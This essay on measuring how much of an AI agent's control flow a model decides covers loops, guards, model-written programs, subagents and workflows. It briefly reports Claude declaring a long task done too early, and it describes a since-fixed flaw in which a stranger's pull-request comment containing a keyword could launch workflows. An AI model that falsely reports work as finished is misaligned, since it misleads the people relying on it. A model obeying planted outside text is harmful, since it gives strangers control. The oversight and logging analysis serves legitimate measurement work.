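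The few branches that remain in code mostly handle errors. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) lists them. If the model's reply has the wrong format or a command takes too long, the code adds an error message to the history and the loop continues. The loop ends when the run reaches its step or cost limit or the model submits its work.

### What a while loop reveals

Programmers call code imperative when it spells out steps in order, and declarative when it describes a structure that other software then carries out. Rombaut recorded the programming construct separately from what drives each agent, and found that an agent written in imperative code does not always have its decisions made by that code.

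| Agent | Main construct | What picks the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Scripts in sequence | Code |
| Aider | While loop | Mostly the user |
| SWE-agent | While loop | Model |
| Cline | A function that calls itself | Model |
| Prometheus | Graph | Model within nodes, model or code between them |

Ark's whole loop is 18 lines of imperative code, and on every turn the model picks one of five actions. *AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a declarative language in which people write "if", "while" and "for each" in a plain text file, and code follows them in the order written. Within each step, the model still runs its own tool-calling loop.

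For one of their baselines, Wang and colleagues put the same workflow into the model's prompt. A human had still written the branches, but the model, rather than code, decided which ones to take. Measuring control flow therefore requires checking whether an interpreter or a model executes the workflow, since a model can depart from "if" statements that an interpreter would enforce.

### How a run stops

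Small differences in how developers write a loop's exit condition can change whether the model or the code decides the last branch. In mini-swe-agent, the model finishes by running a command whose output begins with a fixed completion marker. OpenJarvis' *mini swe agent*, a variant of the same design, ends the run as soon as the model replies without a tool call. If a model paused halfway to summarise its progress without calling a tool, the variant would end the run, whereas the original would treat the reply as a format error and carry on.

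In Ark, the model decides when to stop by choosing an explicit "finish" action, but code then checks the patch and can overrule that decision by sending the model back into the loop.

A preset limit can stop a run that the model hasn't ended. *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026), an experiment built on mini-swe-agent, allowed each run 250 steps and $3. A cost limit is less stable than a step limit, because a change in the provider's prices would change the turn at which it stops the same run. Prometheus builds limits into its graph, with 30 moves for the part that handles bugs and 150 for the part that reproduces them. A run can also end unintentionally. mini-swe-agent cannot shorten its history, so it crashes when the history exceeds the model's context window.

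In Anthropic's kit for building agents on Claude, the last message of a run has a field that shows whether the task succeeded or the run hit a limit. Anyone measuring control flow can check this field, instead of reading every trace, to find the runs that a limit cut short.

### The guard problem

Suppose a loop checks three limits on every turn (steps, cost and elapsed time) and the model makes one choice per turn. A run takes 40 turns, and the model ends it before any limit is reached. The run includes 40 model choices and 120 limit checks, so the raw model share is 40/160, or 25%. This makes it look as if code mostly controlled the run, although the model chose every step. The figure also depends on programming style. Merging the three checks into a single "if" would raise it to 40/80, or 50%, without changing what the agent does. mini-swe-agent already combines the step and cost limits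 under one exception.

The three checks never changed the path, so the same 40 turns would have followed without them, but there would be nothing to run without the model's choices. Leaving the checks out of the count gives 40/40, or 100%, which better describes who chose the route.

A check of this kind is a guard: one outcome lets the run continue as it was, and the other interrupts it. The counting rule is then:

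- Count a model choice every time the run reaches it, provided that at least two next steps were open.
- Count a code branch every time if each outcome leads to different work, as with the priority and standard tickets.
- Count a guard only when it interrupts the run.
- List every guard next to the share, with its threshold and the number of runs it interrupted.

The list matters because an interruption barely changes the share. If the step limit had fired after the 40th turn, the model share would be 40/41, or 98%, even though code had cut the run off before the model finished. Thresholds matter too, because a limit of 30 steps would end this run early but a limit of 250 would not. A guard can also affect a run without firing. For example, the model may hurry if the harness shows it how many steps remain. The rule would not count this effect, and detecting it would take a second set of runs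 with the limit removed.

Weighting by entropy excludes silent guards, since they have 0 bits. It also distinguishes between agents that have the same model share by count. In a 40-turn run of mini-swe-agent, the model continues 39 times and submits once, which is about 0.17 bits per turn, or 6.7 bits in total. A model that spread 40 choices evenly and independently over four tools would decide 80 bits. Both have a model share of 100%, so the report should include the total bits as well. The total for mini-swe-agent is low because it has only one tool.

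The rule does not account for fixed phases. In AutoCodeRover's Django example, the model made four choices. If the code checked the round limit twice and the patch once, the model's raw share is 4/7, or 57%, and excluding those silent guards raises it to 100%. A free loop would have the same share, but here the model could not edit a file or run a test while searching, and it could not have moved the patch phase ahead of the search. A fixed order contains no branch, so no version of model share can measure it. The options field does reflect the restriction, because it lists only seven search functions.

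## Counting branches when the model writes and runs code

In the loops described so far, the model makes one tool call at a time. A model can also write a short program that makes many tool calls and contains its own conditions. Suppose a company asks an agent to check 200 expense claims and request a receipt for every claim above its limit. The agent has one tool that looks up a claim and another that requests a receipt. The model writes this Python program, slightly simplified here:

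```
1  requested = []
2  for id in range(1, 201):
3      claim = await get_claim(id)
4      if claim["amount"] > claim["limit"]:
5          await request_receipt(id)
6          requested.append(id)
7  print("Receipts requested:", requested)
```

If 30 claims are above the limit, the program makes 200 lookups and 30 requests. The model makes only one tool call, to run the code.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes how such a program runs. Claude writes the code and starts it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the system. When the program calls a tool function, it pauses and the developer's software receives a request for that call. The software runs the tool and returns the result, and the program continues. The lookup results stay out of the model's context, and the model receives only what the program printed at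 the end, in this case one line listing 30 claims.

### From CodeAct to Code Mode

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made the idea prominent with a design called CodeAct. Every action in CodeAct is a piece of Python, and the model reads the output or error message before it writes the next piece. The paper tested 17 models, comparing this design with writing tool calls as plain text or as JSON, a structured data format. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, the best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% with code and 53.7% with text. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. These models are long obsolete. The eight open ones solved at most 16% of the tasks in any format, so most of the evidence comes from the nine closed ones.

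GPT-4 took 5.5 turns per task with code and 7.7 with text. Counting each turn as one choice would therefore give over a quarter fewer choices with code, even though the model wrote every condition in that code. Part of the drop comes from the higher success rate with code, because a correct answer ends a run early.

Companies took up the idea in 2025, mainly to save tokens. Many agents reach their tools through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *Code Mode*, a post for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai turned MCP tools into TypeScript functions and gave the model a single tool that runs TypeScript code. They argue that models write code better than tool calls because their training data includes code from millions of real projects but only contrived examples of tool calls. They report that agents handle more tools this way, but give no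 figures.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* followed in November 2025. It presents each tool as a file that the model opens only when needed, which in its example cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. It also says that the agent saves time when the sandbox evaluates an "if" statement, because it doesn't have to wait for the model to do so. In the terms used here, the settler of that branch changes from the model to code.

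In *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post, Carey went further and put the company's whole API, with over 2,500 operations, behind two tools. One searches the operations and the other runs them. Their descriptions take about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million if each operation had its own tool. Since each tool's only argument is a program, the options field for both has to be "open".

OpenAI's Codex works in a similar way. According to *Code mode on v8*, a change to its source code, a tool called `exec` runs JavaScript. The script can call any tool except `exec` and `wait`, which resumes or stops a running script. Under one setting, the model is instructed to use only `exec` and `wait` directly.

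The savings depend on the task. In Anthropic's tests, programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that need only one or two sequential calls per turn, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. Anthropic considers programs a poor fit when the model must think about one result before choosing the next call. Developers therefore have a financial reason to move a branch into a program if the model can state the rule in advance, and to leave it with the model otherwise. The branches left to the model are likely to be harder, but a plain count treats them the same as the others.

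### One logged call, 200 branches

The model could also have handled the expense claims one call at a time, which would have taken 231 turns for 200 lookups, 30 requests and a final answer.

| How the agent works | Branches the model settles | Branches code settles | Model share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call per turn | 231 | 0 | 100% |
| One program | 2 | 200 | 1% |

In the second row, the model chooses to run the program and then chooses to answer. Code decides line 4 for each of the 200 claims. The receipts requested can be the same in both cases.

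Writing the program reduced the model's control over the decisions, but by far less than 99%. The model still determined which claims would need a receipt, though it did so with one rule, written before it had seen any claims. If an employee files a taxi fare of 14,000 yen and the limit is 500 dollars, line 4 compares 14,000 with 500 and requests a receipt. A model reading the claims one by one might have accounted for the currency.

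Anyone measuring control flow should therefore report a second share, which counts the branches where the model either decided the outcome or wrote the rule. In the example, this is 202 out of 202, or 100%. If a person had written the same program in advance and offered it to the model as a tool, both shares would be 1%.

A small setting can move an agent from one row of the table to the other. Anthropic lets developers mark each tool as callable directly, from code, or both. If a tool allows both, the model picks the form, so the same agent could score 100% on one run and 1% on another. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) describes a service where Code Mode is available by default and a client selects it by adding one parameter to the address it connects to. Docker's *Code Mode* documents a command-line flag that forces every agent in a run to call its tools through JavaScript.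 Two measurements of model share are comparable only if both state which form the agent used.

A log of the nested calls contains more than a log of the model's calls, but it still omits the program's conditions. Anthropic attaches a `caller` field to every tool call, which identifies the program that made it, so a developer can trace all 230 calls to one program and see that 30 of the lookups led to a receipt request. But if no claim falls between 90% and 100% of its limit, a program that requests receipts above 90% would produce the same log as one that requests them above 100%.

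### Parsing the program

To count these branches, a measurer needs the program itself and a record of how it ran:

1. Save the program's text, its identifier and the result of every nested tool call.
2. Parse the text and list its conditions and loops.
3. Mark the conditions that affect what the agent does next.
4. Record which outcome each of them had, and how often.
5. Enter each one in the five-field record, with the model as author and code as settler.

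Parsing means turning the text into a tree of its grammatical parts, which Python can do with its own library:

```
import ast
kinds = (ast.If, ast.IfExp, ast.For, ast.While, ast.Try, ast.Match)
for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(program)):
    if isinstance(node, kinds):
        print(node.lineno, type(node).__name__)
```

For the expense program, this prints "2 For" and "4 If". A person still has to look for branches that use none of these constructs. For example, a program can keep a table of functions and pick one by the type of claim, which creates a branch without an "if".

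In the third step, a condition should count only if its outcomes lead to different tool calls, different model calls or a different stopping point, because many conditions in programs only sort data. In Carey's example, the model writes a program that goes through Cloudflare's list of operations and keeps those that concern firewalls or sets of traffic rules. Its "if" runs once for every path in the list, so counting each run would add far more branches than the rest of the session contains. The "if" decides only what goes into the results, which is a choice of content, like the choice of files in Agentless.

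Anthropic's guide has an example similar to the expense claims, in which a script looks up the spending of 20 employees and returns those who exceeded their budgets. The script has no branches under this rule, because it makes the same 20 lookups whatever it finds. But line 4 of the expense program counts as a branch, because it decides whether to send a request.

A "for" loop over a fixed list doesn't count either, because the program can only go through the list. An early exit from a loop does count. Another of Anthropic's examples checks three servers in turn and stops at the first healthy one. If the second server is healthy, the program evaluates the condition twice and never checks the third server.

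For the fourth step, the measurer can insert a line at each counted condition to record its outcome. The measurer has to add these lines before the program runs and store the records where they won't be cut off. Codex cuts a script's output to 10,000 tokens by default, so a long script that prints its branch records could lose some of them. Alternatively, the measurer can rerun the program later with the saved tool results instead of calling the tools again. The rerun can take a different path if the program uses the clock or random numbers. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a function that records such steps for use in a replay.

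The completed entry for line 4 is:

| Branch point | Settler | Author | Time of fixing | Options | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim above its limit? | Code | Model | During the run | 2 | Nobody |

With 30 claims above the limit and 170 at or below it, the branch has an entropy of 0.61 bits per visit, or 122 bits in total. Entropy can be estimated here because the condition ran 200 times. Many conditions in such programs run only once, as in another of Anthropic's examples, where the program reads a whole file if it is small and a summary if it is large. A single visit gives an estimate of 0 bits. Pooling visits across runs requires deciding which conditions are the same branch, because the model may write a different program each time. The count is therefore the safer main figure for model-written code.

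The procedure also applies to shell commands. An agent such as mini-swe-agent can join two commands with `&&`, so that the second runs only if the first succeeds. For example, "run the tests && commit the change" is one tool call containing a branch whose rule the model wrote. Parsing such commands is practical even during a run. Barbaste and colleagues found that the coding agents OpenCode and Mistral Vibe both do it to decide which commands to allow.

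### Programs missing from the log

The program is part of the model's reply, so a full trace contains it, but a log of tool activity may not. *Agent IDE*, a fork of Codex, describes what one of its JavaScript tools logs when a script calls another tool: identifiers for the script and the call, the tool's name, whether it succeeded, and a short summary of the result. The exact result appears only at the most detailed logging level. These fields are enough to count the 230 calls in the expense example, but a reader would need the script itself to know about line 4.

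Even finding the programs can be difficult. In OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through messaging apps, running a script and running a shell command can share the tool name `exec`, so a search by tool name alone would mix the two. OpenClaw labels script events so that software can distinguish them from shell commands.

Harness counters can also mislead. Barbaste and colleagues report that Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, allows 90 steps per turn by default but refunds the steps that run code. Its step counter would therefore omit the steps that contain the model's programs. Anthropic, by contrast, counts every nested call toward its rate limits.

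A Codex script can store a value under a name, and a later script in the same session can load that value and branch on it. The measurer has to save both scripts to explain the branch, because the second contains the condition and the first produced the value that decided it. The measurer should save data from Anthropic's sandboxes promptly, since Anthropic keeps it for at most 30 days.

### Programs that call a model

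The procedure enters code as the settler of every condition it finds, which is wrong if the program asks a model for the answer. Suppose the model had written line 4 like this:

```
4      if await ask_model("Is this expense unusual?", claim) == "yes":
```

A model now decides which branch the program takes, as with the ticket router. This raises the model share from 1% to 100%, although the program's structure is the same and the parser prints the same two lines.

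In this case the function's name shows that it calls a model, but a tool can also call a model without any sign of it in the script. Barbaste and colleagues found that Gemini CLI's file-editing tool asks a model to repair an edit request when the text to be replaced doesn't match the file. A script that calls such a tool in a loop may involve a model's decision at some steps but not others. The measurer has to inspect every function the program calls and match the program against the log of model calls. Scripts that start subagents raise the same problem on a larger scale.

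The model that wrote a program can also intervene while it runs. If a Codex script takes too long, the model receives the output so far and can either wait for more or stop the script. Each of these choices is a branch that the model decides.

### Scripts that outlive their run

Anthropic's post suggests that agents save working code as functions for later use. Cloudflare's version lets a model search its saved snippets and the available tools together, and run a snippet by name. Some harnesses create reusable material without a request from the user. Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes has a background agent that writes and revises reusable scripts and instructions based on completed tasks. They also found that Gemini CLI drafts similar material from past sessions but puts it in an inbox for review.

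After a few months, a folder may contain scripts written by both people and models, with nothing in the code to tell them apart. Someone who assumes that people wrote every file on disk would credit them with rules that no person has read. Each rerun of a saved model-written script would add to the error, because its branches would be counted as human-written again.

Labels can prevent this if the harness adds them when it saves the file. A label should list the model, the date, the run and the name of anyone who reviewed the script. Mistral Vibe already instructs its model to add a co-author line when it commits code to a project, but a script in a separate folder would not have one.

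The measurer also needs a rule for when model-written code starts to count as written by people. *Code mode on v8* lists Codex as a co-author, so a model helped write the software that runs the model's scripts. OpenAI released that software as its own product, so its branches count as written by people. But a script that an agent saves during live use can be run again without review. It should count as model-written until a named person has approved it, and again after any later edit by a model.

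### Who reads the program

An advantage of a program over a tool-calling loop is that the rule is written down before it takes effect. A reviewer can test line 4 like any branch in human-written code, which would be impossible if the model handled the claims one at a time. Code also applies the same rule to every claim, while a model might not do so over 231 turns.

In practice, nobody may get a chance to read the program. In Anthropic's system, the developer's software receives the program with its first tool request, when the program has already started running and is paused. A person could read it then, before the software answers, but the request times out after about four minutes, and Claude typically tries again. A program that needs none of the developer's tools never pauses. OpenClaw handles this better in one respect, because it pauses the time limits on both the script and the agent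 while a person decides whether to approve a call.

An unread program can also do more damage than an unread tool call. If the comparison in line 4 were reversed, the agent would send up to 170 unwanted requests before any output reached the model. If the agent sent each request as a separate tool call, the model or a supervisor might detect the error after the first few.

mbgsec's *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a commentary on Anthropic's post, questions whether tools that a model writes should run immediately, and proposes reviewing new ones and letting agents use the approved ones freely. Review makes sense for a saved script that will run hundreds of times, but much less for a program that runs once, because reading it could take longer than the task is worth. Software can do part of the review for programs that run once. OpenClaw, for example, refuses scripts that try to load outside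 code, and a similar check could stop any script that sends messages inside a loop. Such a check can find the request on line 5, but it can't determine whether line 4 is the right rule for sending it. Measurements should therefore record whether a person read each program before it ran, afterwards, or never.

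## Counting branches when the model creates subagents and workflows

A model can also hand part of its task to another model instance. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code why a website keeps logging its users out. Claude can search the project's files itself or start a subagent to search them. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes how the second option works:

1. Claude calls a tool named Agent. The call gives a type of subagent, such as Explore, which can read files but not change them, and a task message that Claude has written.
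2. Claude Code starts a new model instance. Its context contains the standing instructions for that type and Claude's message, but not the conversation so far.
3. The subagent runs its own tool-calling loop and might read thirty files.
4. The subagent writes a report, and Claude Code passes it to Claude.

The thirty files never enter Claude's context, which is the main reason to delegate. A subagent appears in the main conversation as one tool call and one result, like the expense program in the previous section. Code decided the 200 branches hidden inside that program, but a model decides those inside a subagent.

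### Four choices in one tool call

Starting a subagent involves four choices, and Claude does not always make all of them.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to delegate | Claude, unless the user asks for a subagent | A setting can remove the Agent tool |
| How many to start | Claude | By default, 20 running at once and three layers of nesting |
| What to tell them | Claude writes the task, and the type's author writes the standing instructions | Nothing |
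| Which tools and model they get | The type sets the tools, and Claude can pick the model | A setting can force one model on all of them |

Whenever Claude has the Agent tool, delegating is one option at the same branch as reading a file or running a command, so it doesn't need its own row in the record. A log shows only the turns on which Claude delegated, so a measurer also needs the list of tools Claude had to know when it could have delegated.

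The simplest way to account for the number of subagents is to count each subagent the model starts as one choice. Claude Code doesn't cap the total over a session, but people can narrow the range without fixing the number. For example, Anthropic's `/batch` command has Claude split a large change among 5 to 30 subagents.

Under the rule used so far, the task message counts as content, like the arguments of any tool call. But a subagent gets little other information. Some types of subagent don't load the project's instruction files, so an instruction such as "ignore this folder" reaches them only if Claude repeats it in the message. If Claude leaves it out, the model share stays the same, even though the subagent may do something the user had forbidden.

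The choice of tools affects every branch the subagent reaches later. If Claude picks Explore over the general-purpose type, the subagent can't use the editing tools, so one choice fills in the options field for dozens of later branches. People usually write these types, but in Anthropic's quick start, users ask Claude to write the definition file. Claude Code normally loads a new file within seconds, so Claude can write a type and then select it. If a subagent runs on a cheaper model than the main conversation, the measurer should give a separate count for each model.

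A log can record most of this. OpenAI's *Agents*, the reference for an interface for running agents, lists a separate entry for each request to start a subagent. The entry contains the requesting agent, the task, the model and the reasoning effort. Other entries cover later messages to the subagent, waiting for it, interrupting it and closing it. The start entry has no field for tools. The task may also be encrypted, in which case a measurer would know how many subagents a model started but not what it told them to do.

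### Agent teams

Subagents normally report back to the agent that started them. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, in which the workers are full Claude Code sessions that can message each other. A lead session decides how many teammates to start, unless the user gives a number, and writes a shared list of tasks. The lead can assign the tasks, or a teammate that has finished one can claim the next. When a teammate claims a task, a model has both written the options and chosen among them, as with the research subagents in the kragent.ai example.

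A team can form without anyone asking for one. Claude sometimes names a subagent so that it can message that subagent later. When teams are on, a subagent that Claude names from the main conversation usually starts as a teammate, and Claude Code does not ask the user to confirm. Claude decides whether to name the subagent, and the code determines whether that name makes it a teammate.

Some exchanges between teammates have only one possible outcome, so they should not count as branches. For example, a teammate in planning mode sends its plan to the lead for approval before it edits anything, but Claude Code approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. A measurer who saw the request and the approval in a trace might wrongly record that the lead had a veto.

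Shutting down a teammate is a branch because the teammate can either accept the lead's request and exit or refuse it with an explanation. One model can therefore block another's decision, although the user can still stop the teammate directly.

### Workflows that the model writes

Anthropic added a third arrangement, dynamic workflows, in late May 2026. Its *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* compares the arrangements by who decides what runs next. The table below adds a last column for the author.

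| Arrangement | Who decides what runs next | Who wrote the options or the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents | Claude, turn by turn | Mostly people, who wrote the tools and types |
| Skills (saved instructions) | Claude, following the prompt | Usually a person |
| Agent teams | The lead agent, turn by turn | People wrote the tools, and the lead writes the tasks |
| Workflows | The script | Usually Claude |

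Anthropic's answer for teams is a simplification, since teammates can claim tasks themselves. Its answer for workflows correctly identifies what settles each branch, with some exceptions below, but omits that Claude usually writes the workflow.

To run a workflow, Claude writes a JavaScript program, and a separate runtime executes it in the background. The program starts subagents to read files and run commands, which it cannot do itself. It keeps their results in its own variables and returns a final answer to Claude. Pydantic's *Dynamic Workflow* describes a similar tool in which the model writes Python. The tool is meant for coordination that does not need the main model's judgment after each step.

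Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives a reason to move coordination out of the conversation. Claude sometimes declares a long task done too early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. In a tool-calling loop, the model decides on every turn whether to stop, so it has many chances to stop early. A script that starts one subagent per item will reach item 50 because code controls the loop, though a subagent can still stop early on its own item.

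### One run, three shares

Suppose a user asks Claude to convert 12 files from JavaScript to TypeScript. Claude makes six choices in the main conversation: four commands to look at the project, one call to start a workflow, and the decision to stop and answer. The core of its script, slightly simplified, is:

```
1  results = await pipeline(files, file => {
2      const model = file.lines > 400 ? "opus" : "sonnet"
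3      const check = file.hasTests ? "run its tests" : "write tests for it"
4      return agent("Convert " + file.name + ", then " + check, { model })
5  })
```

The `pipeline` function runs lines 2 to 4 for each file. Line 2 gives long files to a stronger model, and line 3 sets what the subagent does after the conversion. Code decides both branches for each of the 12 files, for a total of 24 branches. Each subagent also makes 15 choices of its own as it reads, edits and tests, for a total of 180 choices.

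| What the count includes | Credited to the model | All branches | Model share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main conversation and script | 6 | 30 | 20% |
| The same, plus the subagents' choices | 186 | 210 | 89% |
| The same, with the script's branches credited to their author | 210 | 210 | 100% |

All three figures are correct, so anyone who publishes one has to say which it is. The 20% covers only the coordination, the 89% covers every step in the run, and the 100% reflects that no person wrote any of the rules the script applied.

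The top-level share depends heavily on the size of the job. With 100 files, Claude would still make six choices while the script decided 200 branches, so the share would fall to 3%. The share that includes subagents would hardly change, at 88% (1,506 of 1,706), because each extra file adds 15 model choices and two code branches. A low top-level share may therefore mean only that the model ran its script on a long list.

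The figures also depend on how Claude organised the work. Claude could have given the 12 subagents the same tasks by starting them itself, with 12 Agent calls instead of the one call that started the workflow. The model would then have made all 197 choices, and every share would be 100%.

If a person had written the script, the three shares would be 20%, 89% and 89%. The gap between 100% and 89% seems small for a change in who designed the whole job. It is small because the script contains only 24 of the 210 branches, even though those 24 determined every subagent's task and model. Anyone reporting the shares should therefore also state who wrote the script.

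Claude Code records some authorship itself. In one of its permission modes, a classifier reviews what subagents do, and Claude Code marks a prompt from a workflow script as text the script computed, so that the classifier does not treat it as a request from the user. Claude receives a subagent's report under a header stating that any approvals in the report carry no authority from the user. If these labels are in the trace, they can help a measurer fill in the author field.

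### When a subagent settles the script's branches

The branches on lines 2 and 3 depend on facts about the files, so code decides them. Many workflow scripts branch on a subagent's answer, so a model decides the branch, as with the ticket router. Anthropic's June article lists common patterns for these scripts, which can also be sorted by whether code or a model decides the branches.

| Pattern | Branch | Settler |
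|---|---|---|
| Classify and act | Which agent gets the task? | A classifier subagent |
| Tournament | Which of two attempts goes through? | A judging subagent |
| Adversarial verification | Does this finding go to the next stage? | A checking subagent |
| Loop until done | Is another round needed? | Code, if it tests for new findings |
| Fan out and synthesize | None, if every item gets the same treatment | |

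If all 24 branches in the example had belonged to the first three kinds, the top-level share would have been 100% instead of 20%. The third row counts as a branch only if a surviving finding leads to more work, such as a repair.

Fanning out to multiple subagents adds no branch, but a model can still influence how many subagents start. In a sample script from Anthropic, one subagent lists the files in a folder, and the script then starts an auditor for each file. If the first subagent misses a file, that file isn't audited. The script also drops the entries of auditors that failed, so a result with 38 entries may come from 40 auditors. Anyone measuring the number of subagents should count those that started, not the results that came back.

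Jarred Sumner combined several of these patterns to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, he used one workflow to work out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and another to translate the files, with hundreds of agents in parallel and two reviewers per file. A loop then repaired the code until the build and the tests ran cleanly. The port took eleven days and produced about 750,000 lines of code. If Sumner decided when to start each workflow, he decided the branches between workflows, and measuring each run separately would miss those decisions.

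### Replaying a workflow

A Claude Code workflow script gets an error if it calls a function that returns the current time or a random number. Claude Code blocks these functions so that a stopped run can resume, which requires the relaunched script to repeat the same subagent calls. Subagents that had finished return their saved results, and the others run again.

This also helps a measurer, because a workflow script follows the same path whenever its inputs and its subagents' results are the same. Claude Code saves the script of every run to a file, so a measurer could add logging lines after the run and relaunch it. Since these lines don't change the subagents' prompts, finished subagents should return their saved results, and the log would show every branch the script took.

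If a subagent fails, relaunching the script may not reproduce the original run. Suppose a script started subagents A, B, C and D in that order and B failed. A relaunch reuses A's result but runs B, C and D again, and their new results may lead the script to take a different branch. The records then contain choices from both runs of C and D, so the measurer has to say whether the count covers one attempt or both.

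Restarts cause a similar problem within a single run. When a subagent stops producing output, Claude Code restarts it from the same prompt, up to five times, but any files the stalled attempt changed stay changed. The stalled attempt's choices should count because they had lasting effects. Each restart also counts as one branch that code decided, by the rule for guards.

### Who decides to use a workflow

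A user can ask for a workflow in plain words or type the keyword "ultracode" in a prompt. In both cases the user decides to have a workflow, and Claude decides what it contains. If ultracode is turned on as a setting for the whole session, Claude also decides which tasks warrant a workflow. It may turn one request into several workflows, such as one to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the result.

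The setting also lifts the cap of 20 on the subagents that Claude starts directly, and turns off Claude Code's warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents. A cap of 1,000 agents per workflow run remains. Anyone measuring control flow should record whether ultracode was on, since it affects both whether Claude delegates and to how many subagents.

The keyword now works only in prompts that a person types. Before version 2.1.210, it also worked in text from outside the session, including comments on a pull request. A stranger without access to the session could have decided this branch by leaving a comment containing the keyword.

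### Copilot's workflows

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offers the same choice between model and code. In January, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's command-line version would delegate to built-in agents for exploring, testing, planning and reviewing when that seemed appropriate. A later command, `/fleet`, has Copilot assign work to subagents and coordinate them. GitHub's *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026), posted October 1, describes an alternative in which a program fixes the steps, where agents are used and what happens to their results.

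In *Dynamic Workflows*, Sizikov (2026) converted a small customer-support system to the new form. Previously, a text file described the flow and a model was supposed to follow it. In the new version, code calls one agent to translate the customer's message, another to judge its mood, and then one of three agents to reply, depending on the mood.

Sizikov values workflows because they set the coordination in code. Here, code sets the order of the stages, but at the one remaining branch, the agent that judges the mood chooses who replies.

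Excluding the choices inside each agent, the model share stays at 100% even though the number of model choices falls from four to one. If Copilot had coordinated the flow itself, it would have made all four choices by picking three agents in turn and then deciding to stop. The workflow has only one branch, which a model decides.

If the mood agent fails, the script decides the remaining branch by treating the message as neutral, so a furious customer could get a reply from the agent that handles information requests. Claude Code's built-in research workflow handles such failures more carefully. When its checking agents can't examine a claim, it lists the claim as unverified rather than refuted.

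In another of GitHub's examples, two models jointly decide a single branch. Code collects unresolved review comments, asks both models whether each comment still matters, and reports the comment only if both answer yes. The record should list both models as settling the branch, with a note that code requires them to agree.

Even when code fixes the steps, a model may have written that code. GitHub lets users write a workflow or have Copilot write it, and Sizikov had Copilot write one from the existing project. As in Claude Code, a model then writes the code that settles the branches. Users can intervene more in a Copilot workflow, because it can pause for review or ask them a question. A Claude Code workflow can't take such input during a run, apart from permission prompts, so Anthropic advises users who want to sign off on each stage to run the stages as separate workflows.

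On October 28, by contrast, GitHub (2026) introduced projects, in which the user sets a goal and Copilot runs "as many agents as the work needs". Anyone measuring Copilot therefore has to specify which of these features was in use.

### Folding subagents into one loop

Some developers are removing subagents altogether. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 22, 2026) advises companies to consider folding routers, planners and specialist subagents into a single main loop. It describes a typical design that starts with a classifier for the customer's intent, followed by a fixed reasoning pipeline, groups of users and separate branches for recommendations, with an orchestrator on top. It argues that the model often no longer needs most of this, and that one clear system prompt, four or five data tools and firm checks on the output would cover most cases.

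Anthropic reports that across several enterprise deployments, a single agent with skills frequently produced better work than a design with subagents, often faster and at lower cost. However, the article gives no figures for these comparisons, and Anthropic sells the model that takes over these decisions. Anthropic plausibly attributes the excess structure to companies' tendency to give each team its own subagent, so that the agent's design copies the organisation chart.

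The advice is consistent with Anthropic's promotion of workflows with hundreds of subagents. The October article still recommends subagents for parallel work, verification and tasks that overload a single context. The June article argues that workflows written in advance tend to be generic because they have to handle every edge case, while Claude can write one for the task at hand. Both articles recommend replacing structure that people wrote beforehand, either with a script the model writes or with choices it makes turn by turn.

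The second replacement raises the model share. Suppose a request passes through one model classifier and two branches in code before it reaches a specialist subagent, which makes five choices. The model decides six of the eight branches, or 75%. If a single loop handles the same request with six model choices, the share rises to 100%, although the number of model choices is the same.

However, each of those choices may have more options. If the specialist had two tools, it had three options per turn, counting the option to stop. A single loop with five tools has six, which raises the maximum entropy of each choice from 1.58 to 2.58 bits. If one of the additional tools issues refunds, the single loop can issue one on any turn unless a check in the harness blocks it, whereas the specialist could not have issued one at all. Anthropic accordingly lists separate permissions among the strengths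 of subagents.

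## Scoring a framework from its documentation and source code

A developer choosing a framework, or an auditor reviewing one for approval, may want to know how much of the control flow it leaves to the model before anyone has built an agent with it. They have no runs to count yet, but they can read the documentation and usually the source code. Cihon and colleagues, who scored agents from their code in early 2025, point out that reading code costs less than running agents and can't cause harm during the test.

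A framework has no model share of its own, because the share depends on what developers build with it. A reader can instead fill in a score sheet with one row for every feature that can pick the next step. The row states who can settle that branch (the model, code or a person) and who settles it if the developer changes nothing. The work takes six steps:

1. Pin one version of the framework, so that others can check the same code.
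2. List the routing features in the documentation.
3. Record the default setting of each feature.
4. Trace the main loop in the source code, from the model call to every exit, and correct the list.
5. Have two people score the features separately.
6. Publish how far they agreed, along with the scores.

The same steps work for a finished harness, and most of the published studies are of harnesses.

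### Routing features in the documentation

Krishnamaneni (2026) reviewed the official Python documentation of four frameworks on November 16, 2026, for *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, a paper mainly about voting among agents. The review checked each framework for a supervisor that assigns work, a hierarchy of supervisors, handoffs between equals, and routing that depends on the current run. It separated features that the documentation names from arrangements that a developer would have to build from them. Of the 16 entries, 11 are named features. The other five are hierarchies in all four frameworks and handoffs in CrewAI.

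The table lists the routing features from the audit. The last column adds what would decide each branch, based on the test used earlier for the ticket router.

| Framework | Documented routing feature | Settler |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conditional edges and commands | Depends on what the routing function reads |
| CrewAI | Flow router | Depends on what the routing function reads |
| AutoGen | Model-based choice of the next speaker | Model |
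| OpenAI Agents SDK | Model-directed or code-directed routing | The developer chooses |

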